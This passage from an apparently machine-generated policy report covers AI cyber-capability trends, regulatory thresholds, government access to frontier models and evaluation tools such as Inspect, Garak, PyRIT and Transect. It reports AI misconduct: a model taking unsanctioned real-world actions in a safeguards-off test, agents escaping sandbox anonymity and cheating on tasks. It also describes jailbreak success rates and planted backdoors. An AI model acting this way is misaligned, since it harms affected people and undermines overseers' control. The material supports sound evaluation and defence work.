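A hospital planner using the older figure would expect that in two years models could handle a short part of an intrusion. With the newer figure, the planner would expect them to handle work that would take an expert more than a full day. Neither calculation is a forecast, and AISI warns against reading its curve as one.

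When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) left out one model at a time, its estimated doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, equivalent to 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold growth a year. METR's data on software tasks, which are related but broader, gave 4.2 months. This agreement makes it unlikely that the fast growth is specific to AISI's tasks. The change from 8 months to 4.7 is harder to interpret. The 8-month trend in AISI's December 2025 report started in early 2023, so the later starting point of the 4.7-month estimate may explain part of the apparent acceleration.

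The bigger problem is that AISI had few long tasks. Only six took eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. If a model never fails, evaluators cannot tell at what task length its success rate would start to fall. Without the limit, AISI could not calculate a horizon at all. AISI had also timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Officials who want to keep using this indicator therefore have to keep paying experts to build and time longer tasks.

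Critics also question what the horizon measures. The essay *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that the longer tasks in METR's set tend to require more specialist knowledge. A rising horizon could therefore mean that models are getting better at sustained work, or that they know more. The distinction may not matter much to someone defending a hospital, since an attacker benefits either way. It matters more for predicting whether a model that can do eight hours of expert work could also run a simple week-long operation.

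### The open-weight lag as warning time

Testers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February on short cyber tasks, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

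Epoch AI got a similar result in October 2026 with a newer model and its own index of cyber tests. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI put the average lag in general capability at only four months since January 2026. A government that used the general figure for cyber planning might therefore underestimate how much time it had.

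Defenders can use the lag to prepare, as some did with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and at first restricted it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities. About five months later, Anthropic researchers found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits autonomously, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI had also assessed the model and ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

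The usable warning is shorter than the lag between a closed model's release and the appearance of an open-weight rival. If hospitals need two months to agree on a plan and four to replace vulnerable software, a seven-month lag leaves them one month to spare, and a four-month lag leaves them two months late. Attackers who steal an account or find a jailbreak can use the closed model before any open-weight rival appears, but officials who test it before release get a little extra time.

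Open-weight models may also make attacks cheaper. AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later with similar results on short tasks. The comparison uses advertised prices and covers only tasks that both models always solved, but a 45-fold difference would let a gang try many more targets for the same money.

### Compute thresholds in law

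Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for the main training stage is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

That is just over the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for identifying models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI notes, but far below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses such risks, but the developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California counts the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training, according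 to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records for capability (Radar Digital). He attributed this to rapid progress in training methods. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models used "considerably less". backslashN calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

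Kaplan's reported statement is a problem for California's definition of a frontier model, because a model can be among the world's most capable and still fall outside it. Anthropic itself may still have to publish a safety framework. California's duties to do so apply to a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained at least one model over the state's threshold, and "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed it. A company whose models all stay below the threshold would be exempt from these duties. In the EU, a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would still be well over the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, and the statement does not show how many Claude models, if any, fell below that.

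A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that new laws relied on the assumption that larger-scale pretraining was the path to greater capability, just as companies were turning to methods that let models reason for longer when in use, which adds work that training compute does not include.

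California's law requires the state's technology department to recommend to the legislature each year whether to update the law's definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). Spending is one possible alternative to compute. A bill in Michigan would cover any organisation that had spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model (Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*). A spending test has the advantage that it can also count the long series of experiments that, as Denain and Wu point out, comes before the final training run. But neither spending nor compute would catch a small group that downloads a powerful open-weight model and cheaply removes its safeguards.

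There is still a good case for using compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and officials can check it from records without access to the model. Nobody has to build a test, and the result does not depend on how well a tester prompts the model. An office with a small staff can use the filter to decide which developers to contact first. It works best with a low threshold, because a harmless model that exceeds the threshold then requires only some paperwork and perhaps a quick test. Officials also need another way to catch models that the filter misses, such as a short cyber test of every prominent open-weight release.

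### Capability thresholds

Developers write most capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some companies specify in advance in their safety frameworks which abilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber capability, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The table compares that level with the legal thresholds for compute.

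| Threshold | Who sets it | Who measures it | What must happen when a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 10<sup>25</sup> operations | EU legislators; the Commission can amend it | The developer, which must notify the Commission | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and report serious incidents |
| California: 10<sup>26</sup> operations | State legislators | The developer | The developer must publish a transparency report; a large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework |
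| OpenAI: "Critical" cyber capability | OpenAI | OpenAI, sometimes with outside testers | OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

"Critical" is much closer to the harm than any count of operations, and reaching it has a much more severe consequence, but it is harder to apply. Two competent testers given the same records should agree on whether a model used 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but they could easily disagree about how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a system has to be. Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated networks, which showed serious ability. But those networks have no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model had reached a level like "Critical".

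The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy has stressed that any commitment of this kind also depends on the quality of the tests. If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, the model can cross the threshold without anyone noticing. California leaves the choice of method to companies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

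To act in time, a government has to set its alert below the capability level it is worried about. Suppose it wants hospitals to be ready before models can reliably complete eight-hour intrusions. If it tests models every six months and hospitals need six months to prepare, a model could pass the alert level the day after a test, and hospitals would not be ready until a year later. If the horizon doubles every eight months, the alert should therefore be set at about 2 hours 50 minutes. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the alert should be set at about 1 hour 22 minutes. More frequent testing would allow a higher alert level and so fewer false alarms.

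### The costs of missed risks and false alarms

If officials set a threshold too high, they miss dangerous models or incidents. California's AI safety law, for example, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill before he signed this one, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both, called the veto a mistake.

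If the threshold is too low, officials spend scarce testing time on harmless models and may delay useful ones. If a false alarm had kept Mythos Preview from everyone, for example, the trusted defenders could not have used it to find those 10,000 vulnerabilities. Hospitals that receive several false warnings in a row may also ignore the next one.

A simple calculation shows how these costs affect the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a model really is dangerous, *M* the cost of failing to act if it is, and *F* the cost of acting if it is not. If acting would prevent the harm, it is the cheaper choice on average when

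*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a successful attack would cost £99 million. Officials should order an extra round of testing that costs £1 million when the chance of danger exceeds 1%, but they should delay a release at a cost of £33 million only when the chance exceeds 25%. Because different actions need different thresholds, a government could use a low one to trigger tests, a higher one to warn hospitals, and the highest to ask a developer to hold back a model.

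The formula also shows why it matters who chooses the threshold. When a false alarm delays a release, the company bears most of the loss, while hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the harm from a missed risk. The company knows its model best and has a reputation to protect, but it still has a financial reason to set its threshold higher than a hospital would want.

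## Getting access to the models

A government that does not want to rely on a company's own measurements has to run its own tests on the model. Officials can download an open-weight model, but for a closed one they need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. They also need the right kind of access, because they cannot answer some questions by typing prompts into a public product.

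### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the calculations inside the model and the ability to train it further (fine-tuning). White-box access gives a full view of those calculations and the ability to change them. The table covers the main forms of access within these levels, along with the public product and internal documents.

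| Access | Question it helps a tester answer | Security risk for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What can an ordinary customer get the model to do? | Almost none beyond the risk of selling the product |
| Interface with safeguards switched off | What could the model do for someone who got past its safeguards? | A dishonest tester, or a thief with the tester's login, could use it in a real attack |
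| Visible reasoning | Did the model fail because it lacked the ability, or because it refused or held back? | Rivals could train their own models on leaked reasoning |
| Right to fine-tune | What could the model do after someone had trained away its refusals? | Leaked training data and methods would help others do the same |
| Weights and internal calculations | Does the model have a backdoor or an ability that prompts do not bring out? | Someone could steal the model or copy its design |
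| Internal documents | What did the developer's own tests find, and what did they leave out? | Leaks could reveal trade secrets, hazardous biology or weak points in the filters |

Suppose a tester uses the public version of a new closed model to find out whether it could take over a hospital's network. The product may refuse the task, which shows that its safeguards worked on that attempt but not whether the model could do it. Usage limits may also prevent the tester from repeating the attempt often enough to get a reliable result. And if the tester finds that the model is dangerous, criminals will already be able to buy access to it.

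Before release, a developer can give testers a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and can switch off the filters. The testers can then measure the model's ability, turn the filters back on and see how much they block. This access is risky even with honest testers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI test with safeguards off and internet access on, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

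Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning shows that a model recognised the hospital task as an attack and decided not to try, its low score is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. The written reasoning does not always accurately describe how a model reached its answer, so testers should treat it as a clue rather than proof.

Grey-box access can also reveal rare behaviour, because it can show testers the probability a model assigns to each possible next token. A tester who sees only finished answers has to estimate those probabilities by asking repeatedly. If a model would produce a particular dangerous instruction once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.90). A tester with access to the probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact wording by multiplying the probabilities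 of its tokens. The method is less useful for a long attack with tools, which could succeed in countless different ways. Developers have a reason to keep these probabilities private, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and architecture.

Fine-tuning is most informative when attackers could do it too, as they can with any open-weight model. For a closed model that customers cannot fine-tune, the result mainly shows what could happen if someone stole the weights.

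White-box testers can alter the numbers inside a model while it runs and watch for hidden behaviour. On open-weight models, such methods have uncovered harmful abilities that testers had missed using prompts alone. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model. Officials can therefore examine GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, more deeply than they can the leading American models. But downloading the weights does not give them the developer's training data or internal test reports.

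Developers have shared very different amounts of information with evaluators. OpenAI gave METR, the group behind the time-horizon method, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could not check this without seeing those results. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI much more for tests of safeguards, including several versions of their filters and lists of known weaknesses.

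Developers can reduce the risks of wider access by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through an interface, issuing accounts that expire, logging everything a tester does, or requiring especially sensitive work to happen on their premises. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could already offer grey-box access with such precautions. They suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for models with a large jump in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the test.

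### How much time testers get

Outside testers often get a week or less to test a model. AISI and Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A team with that little time can run its existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but it usually cannot build a new simulation, repair a test that fails for technical reasons and run everything again. A low score after a week may therefore reflect the short testing time more than the model's limits.

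The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. The US framework allows up to 30 calendar days, usually 20 to 22 business days, so its maximum is close to the EU's minimum. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the original US proposal was 90 days.

Longer testing takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. It can also make the results less relevant, because the developer may keep changing the model during those four weeks and release a different version from the one officials tested.

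Better access can partly make up for a short testing period. For example, testers who can see token probabilities don't have to repeat a question as many times. Extra documents help less, since a team with five days may not have time to read them.

### Access in Britain, the United States and the EU

| | Britain | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements and Executive Order 14409 | The AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice |
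| Time before release | Whatever the developer agrees to | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | At least 20 business days for most evaluations under the code |
| If a developer refuses | AISI cannot compel it | The order creates no penalty, but the government has used other powers | The European Commission can fine it |

Developers have let AISI test models before release since 2023, and those tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. But AISI cannot legally require developers to give it access, and changing that would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

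In the US, CAISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often gave it models with reduced or no safeguards.

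President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with several steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development crosses that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
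3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order also states that this process does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

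Agencies finished the framework in August but have not published it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 7 August that many details remained confidential. Secrecy about the test itself is easy to defend, because publishing it might show attackers what to try, but outsiders also cannot tell which models the framework covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

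The relationship between Washington and the developers is also only partly voluntary. In summer 2026, the government banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass its safeguards. It later lifted the ban. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer takes a much greater risk by declining a voluntary review in Washington than in London, because it has to consider what else the US government might do.

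The European Commission has had the clearest legal powers since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

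These are mainly powers to investigate, and they do not guarantee that officials will see every new model before customers do. The code of practice does more to provide for early testing, but companies choose whether to sign it, and signatories promise evaluators only "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues interpret that as at least black-box access to a version of the model with few safeguards and visible reasoning, but a developer could interpret the word more narrowly.

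### The September 2026 interruption

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber security and life sciences, to a set of US organisations. AISI had not tested it. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones. In the same week AISI did test OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability.

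On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered the models released that week.

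A British official confirmed the report on 25 September. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI had tested Astra three weeks earlier, so either US agencies had already finished with that model or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

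On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), American developers can now share models early without coming into conflict with the administration, though they are still not required to share them.

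The widely quoted figure of 17 days is the time between the two press reports, but AISI waited longer than that for Mythos 5.1. If it received the model only after the reversal, it waited about five weeks while US organisations were already using it. Five weeks is a substantial part of the four to seven months that defenders may have before open-weight models catch up.

AISI lost access because of a decision in Washington, even though it had worked with both companies for years. Britain's access therefore depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as the developers. The quick reversal suggests that Britain had some influence, but a minister had to intervene to restore an arrangement that AISI had treated as routine.

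### Should developers have to give access?

Voluntary agreements are quick to make and change. AISI began testing without waiting for an act of Parliament, and CAISI could revise its agreements when its priorities changed. A law that specified the forms of access in detail might soon be out of date, since models and testing methods change within months.

Companies may also show more to a partner than to an inspector. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed known weaknesses in their filters because testers could help fix them. If the same disclosure could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers might insist on handing over only the legal minimum. This is plausible but hard to check, because the Commission has had its powers for only four months. Cooperation has drawbacks even without fines. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies in the US framework may get closer help with security but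 also face more probing questions about their models' design and training data.

The September interruption is the best evidence for making access compulsory. An institute with a legal right to test models could plan its staff and computing around new releases, and a company under pressure from another government could point to its legal duty to give access. A legal requirement also treats competitors equally. Under a voluntary system, a developer that waits four weeks for a test may lose customers to one that refuses testing, and CAISI's five agreements did not bind any other developer.

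An institute that needs a company's permission for its next test is also less independent, because it has a reason to soften its criticism of the current model. That does not mean AISI has done so, but outsiders would find its praise more convincing if companies could not deny it access.

But a British law would not have solved the whole problem in September. A government can most easily enforce a duty to give access by keeping a company's products off its market, and Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain. The EU probably has the same problem, because its rules mostly apply once a developer puts a model on the European market. British law also could not prevent the US government from imposing export controls, which would leave a company facing contradictory orders.

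A law could guarantee minimum access, such as 20 business days with a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and leave access to fine-tuning, internal calculations and most documents to voluntary agreements. This would protect the most important tests without requiring legislators to predict every testing method. The arrangement would still need enough skilled testers to use the time, and it would work best for models that companies want to sell in that country.

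### Where British legislation stands

As of mid-November 2026, AISI still had no power to compel developers to give it access to their models. In October, Narayan planned to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As Butcher describes them, the amendments would tighten the duty of critical infrastructure operators to report AI-related breaches but would not require developers to submit models for testing.

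A separate proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, would make it illegal to develop superintelligent AI in Britain. It would also require the government to watch for and limit systems that might lead to superintelligence, and officials would probably need some access to models to do that. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present it on 8 September. Few private member's bills like this one become law without government support. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has pledged to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards.

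## Software for testing and verifying AI systems

Testers who have access to a model need software to give it hundreds of tasks, record its replies and score them. Other programs help them read long records and calculate results. Separate verification tools check whether a model file is the one officials tested. Most of this software is free, and public bodies wrote much of it.

### How Inspect runs a test

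AISI made its testing framework, Inspect, open source in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, a software organisation. The documentation, AISI's *Inspect*, includes a small example that tests whether a model gives sound cyber security advice. It has four parts:

1. **The dataset** is a table of questions and ideal answers. One question asks how to store passwords securely for a login system. The ideal answer is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt (methods that scramble passwords so that a thief cannot easily recover them).
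2. **The solver** is the method by which the model attempts each question. Here it tells the model to act as a security expert and reply in a few words, then sends the question.
3. **The scorer** grades the reply. A correct answer may use different words from the ideal one, so a second model judges whether the two match.
4. **The log** keeps the questions, replies and grades, and a tester can read them in a web browser.

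A tester starts a task with a one-line command that names the task and the model, and can run the same test on a competitor's model by changing the model's name.

By default, Inspect's scorer uses the model under test to grade its own answers. A model that gets password storage wrong may well mark its own mistake as correct, so the example uses a grader from another company. The log is most useful when a score looks odd. If a model gets 40%, the tester can check the log to see whether the model gave bad advice or refused half the questions because they mentioned passwords.

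Tests of agents have the same four parts, but the solver is more elaborate. In one of AISI's examples, the model has to find a "flag", a piece of text hidden on a Linux computer. The solver lets it run commands and Python code, submit up to three answers and exchange up to 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the answer contains the flag, so no second model is necessary. The message limit stops an agent from running up a large bill, but a model that needs 40 messages fails.

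The agent works inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to keep its commands from affecting other computers. A sandbox can reveal information in ways its builders did not expect. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and one of its human operators.

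Inspect is widely used. CAISI runs its evaluations on it, and AISI reports that Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. A shared tool makes it easier for institutes to repeat each other's tests, but a fault in Inspect could affect all its users at once.

AISI also keeps the software up to date. The package listing for AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) gives a release date of 20 May 2026, and the documentation's examples now use GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released in September. A separate collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection and accepts changes only from contributors it has approved in advance, according to its *inspect-evals 0.22.0*.

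### Other tools for running tests

Singapore's Project Moonshot is easier to use for people who do not write code. It has a web interface, ready-made question sets and automated attacks that try to make a model misbehave. *Project Moonshot*, from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a version that companies can build into their software pipelines, so that the tests rerun whenever a developer updates the application. The tests cover four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The first batch of tests suits applications that answer questions, which is a serious limit now that many public bodies are buying AI agents.

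Singapore has begun to fill that gap. In October 2026 it launched a starter kit for testing agents, which covers the tools an agent uses, the data it reaches and the decisions it makes (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023) was still under development in early 2026. A snapshot of its code, from a beta edition, shows a change on 3 February 2026.

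NIST's Dioptra is meant for experiments with attacks on AI systems. Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* that its modular design lets researchers swap in a different dataset, model, attack or defence without changing the rest. For example, a hospital's engineers could alter X-ray images slightly so that a model misses tumours, then measure how much a defence helps. Dioptra also covers poisoned training data and attempts to extract information from a model by querying it.

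NIST published the first full release of Dioptra in July 2024. It added a record of every element of an experiment so that others can reproduce it, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. In *NIST re-releases Dioptra tool to combat AI security threats*, Huang called its scope "a bit limited" because it worked only with models on the user's own machines. That rules out most leading closed models. The Commerce Department still lists Dioptra, but that doesn't show how actively NIST develops it, so teams would do well to check the code's recent history before relying on it.

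The Japan AI Safety Institute published an open-source evaluation tool in 2025. It combines automatic tests of a model with a questionnaire about the organisation's own practices, and sorts the results by the institute's ten perspectives on AI safety, which include privacy, fairness and security. The questionnaire can reveal problems that prompting the model would not, such as a missing plan for incidents, but its results are reliable only if the organisation answers accurately.

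Two scanners from American companies focus on attacks. Garak, which the chipmaker NVIDIA maintains, works much like the scanners that look for known flaws in a computer network. Its "probes" send a model many hostile prompts, such as a forbidden request in encoded text, and its "detectors" check whether each reply shows that the attack worked. A first scan takes little preparation. But some detectors look for particular words, so they can miss a harmful reply that uses different words or flag a harmless one.

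PyRIT, from Microsoft, is a toolkit for building attacks on AI systems. A tester can have one model attack another over several turns, rephrasing the request in response to each refusal, while a scorer judges whether the attack has succeeded. This is closer to what a determined person would do, but it takes more programming. Both companies were releasing new versions in 2025, and testers should use a recent one.

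### Reading what agents did

A pass rate doesn't show why an agent failed a task. The agent may have lacked the skill, refused the task or looked for a program that the tester forgot to install. The evidence is in the transcripts, the full records of the agent's messages and actions, but few teams have time to read thousands of them.

Inspect Scout, built by AISI and Meridian Labs, searches transcripts with small programs called scanners. Some scanners match text patterns, and others use a language model to judge the content. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives examples of scanners that detect refusals, attempts to use missing tools and signs that a model has identified its task as a test. Scout also reads records from other companies' software, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, so a team can use it without running its tests in Inspect.

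CAISI had too many transcripts to check each one by hand for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the centre built its own system on Inspect, with language models as reviewers.

Scanners also make mistakes, so AISI advises testers to compare a sample of a scanner's results with human judgements, and to use several people where the question is subjective, such as whether an output was harmful. The sample should include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones will reveal false alarms but not the cases it missed.

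Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, is for single runs that are too long to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the tool on a run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent delegated parts of the work to 79 sub-agents, and together they generated 13 million tokens, or very roughly 20,000 pages. The sub-agents generated 89% of that, which a reviewer who read only the main agent's part would have missed.

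Transect puts the whole run on one timeline, with recorded events, token use and labels for what the agent was doing at each stage. Each label links to the passage it describes. In this run the timeline showed a lot of operational work and manuscript writing but little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses, which a reader of the finished paper might not have noticed.

Language models write most of those labels, using categories that the tester defines. Transect can query one model several times, or query several models, and report how often the labels agree. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement does not establish that a label is correct. Five models could all mislabel an attempt to cheat as ordinary troubleshooting. Someone with the right expertise still has to read the important parts of the transcript.

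### Deciding how many runs to make

Models do not always give the same answer, so testers repeat each task. A fixed number of repeats wastes money on tasks that a model always passes and may be too few for tasks with uncertain results. AISI's optstop, an add-on for Inspect, checks the results during the test. It stops the test when the estimate is precise enough or when more runs no longer change the range of uncertainty. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end.

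*Knowing When to Stop* reports that, in a test with 200 questions and ten attempts at each, optstop cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% across nine settings, with overall conclusions equivalent to those of the full test. This left between 60 and 860 runs instead of 2,000. AISI's *Optimal stopping* cautions that fewer runs can be cut when fewer were planned. The trials used public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and writing, so they are weak evidence about tests of long cyberattacks, where each run is expensive and teams plan few.

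Stopping a test early is most dangerous when successes are rare, because a short test will probably miss them, so optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. A cautious team can first use "shadow mode", where the full test runs and optstop only reports when it would have stopped.

HiBayES, also from AISI, analyses results after the tests have run. Ten tasks with 20 attempts each give 200 results, but the results are not independent, because a model that solves a task once will often solve it again. HiBayES accounts for this grouping of results by task, and AISI's paper *HiBayES* recommends it particularly for small sets of expensive tests. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares several methods and finds that those that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates and could suggest differences between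 models that were not real. A team needs someone with statistical training to set up HiBayES and explain its output.

### Checking that the deployed file is the tested one

Suppose an institute tests an open-weight model in March, and a hospital group installs it in June. Somebody could have changed the files in between, by accident or to plant a backdoor. A cryptographic signature lets the hospital check:

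1. Before it starts testing, the institute calculates a hash of every file in the model. A hash is a short fingerprint. With the common SHA-256 method it is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one.
2. The institute puts the names and hashes of the files in a list, called a manifest.
3. After the tests, it signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the institute holds.
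4. The hospital checks the signature with the institute's public key, which it has to get from a source it trusts. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this manifest and that nobody has altered it since.
5. The hospital calculates the hashes of its own files and compares them with the manifest.

If everything matches, the hospital has the files that the institute tested, unless someone has stolen the key or broken the signature algorithm. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, maintains free software that automates these steps. New signing systems should be able to switch to another algorithm because of the cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026.

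A developer's signature shows where the files came from, but the developer may have signed a version that no official saw. Only the tester's signature, or a hash the tester recorded, can show that these are the files that were tested.

A valid signature and matching hashes are not evidence of how the model behaves. If testers missed a backdoor in March, the signature will still be valid in June and the backdoor will still be there. The manifest also covers only the files it lists. The hospital could add new instructions, switch off a filter or give the model access to patients' records, and every hash would still match.

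A mismatched hash does not prove that the model is dangerous either. Engineers often compress a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper machines, and this changes the hash. Compression can also change the model's behaviour, so the hospital should ask for a new test, but it need not assume an attack.

A model can perform badly even when its files are correct if the company hosting it sets it up incorrectly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models (and unconnected with Singapore's Project Moonshot), released a tool for checking outside companies that host its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives reference scores from the company's own service, such as 98.4 on a set of competition mathematics problems, along with the settings used. A host that scores 85 with the same settings has probably made a set-up mistake. The comparison would be much less likely to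 catch a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

### What hardware attestation adds

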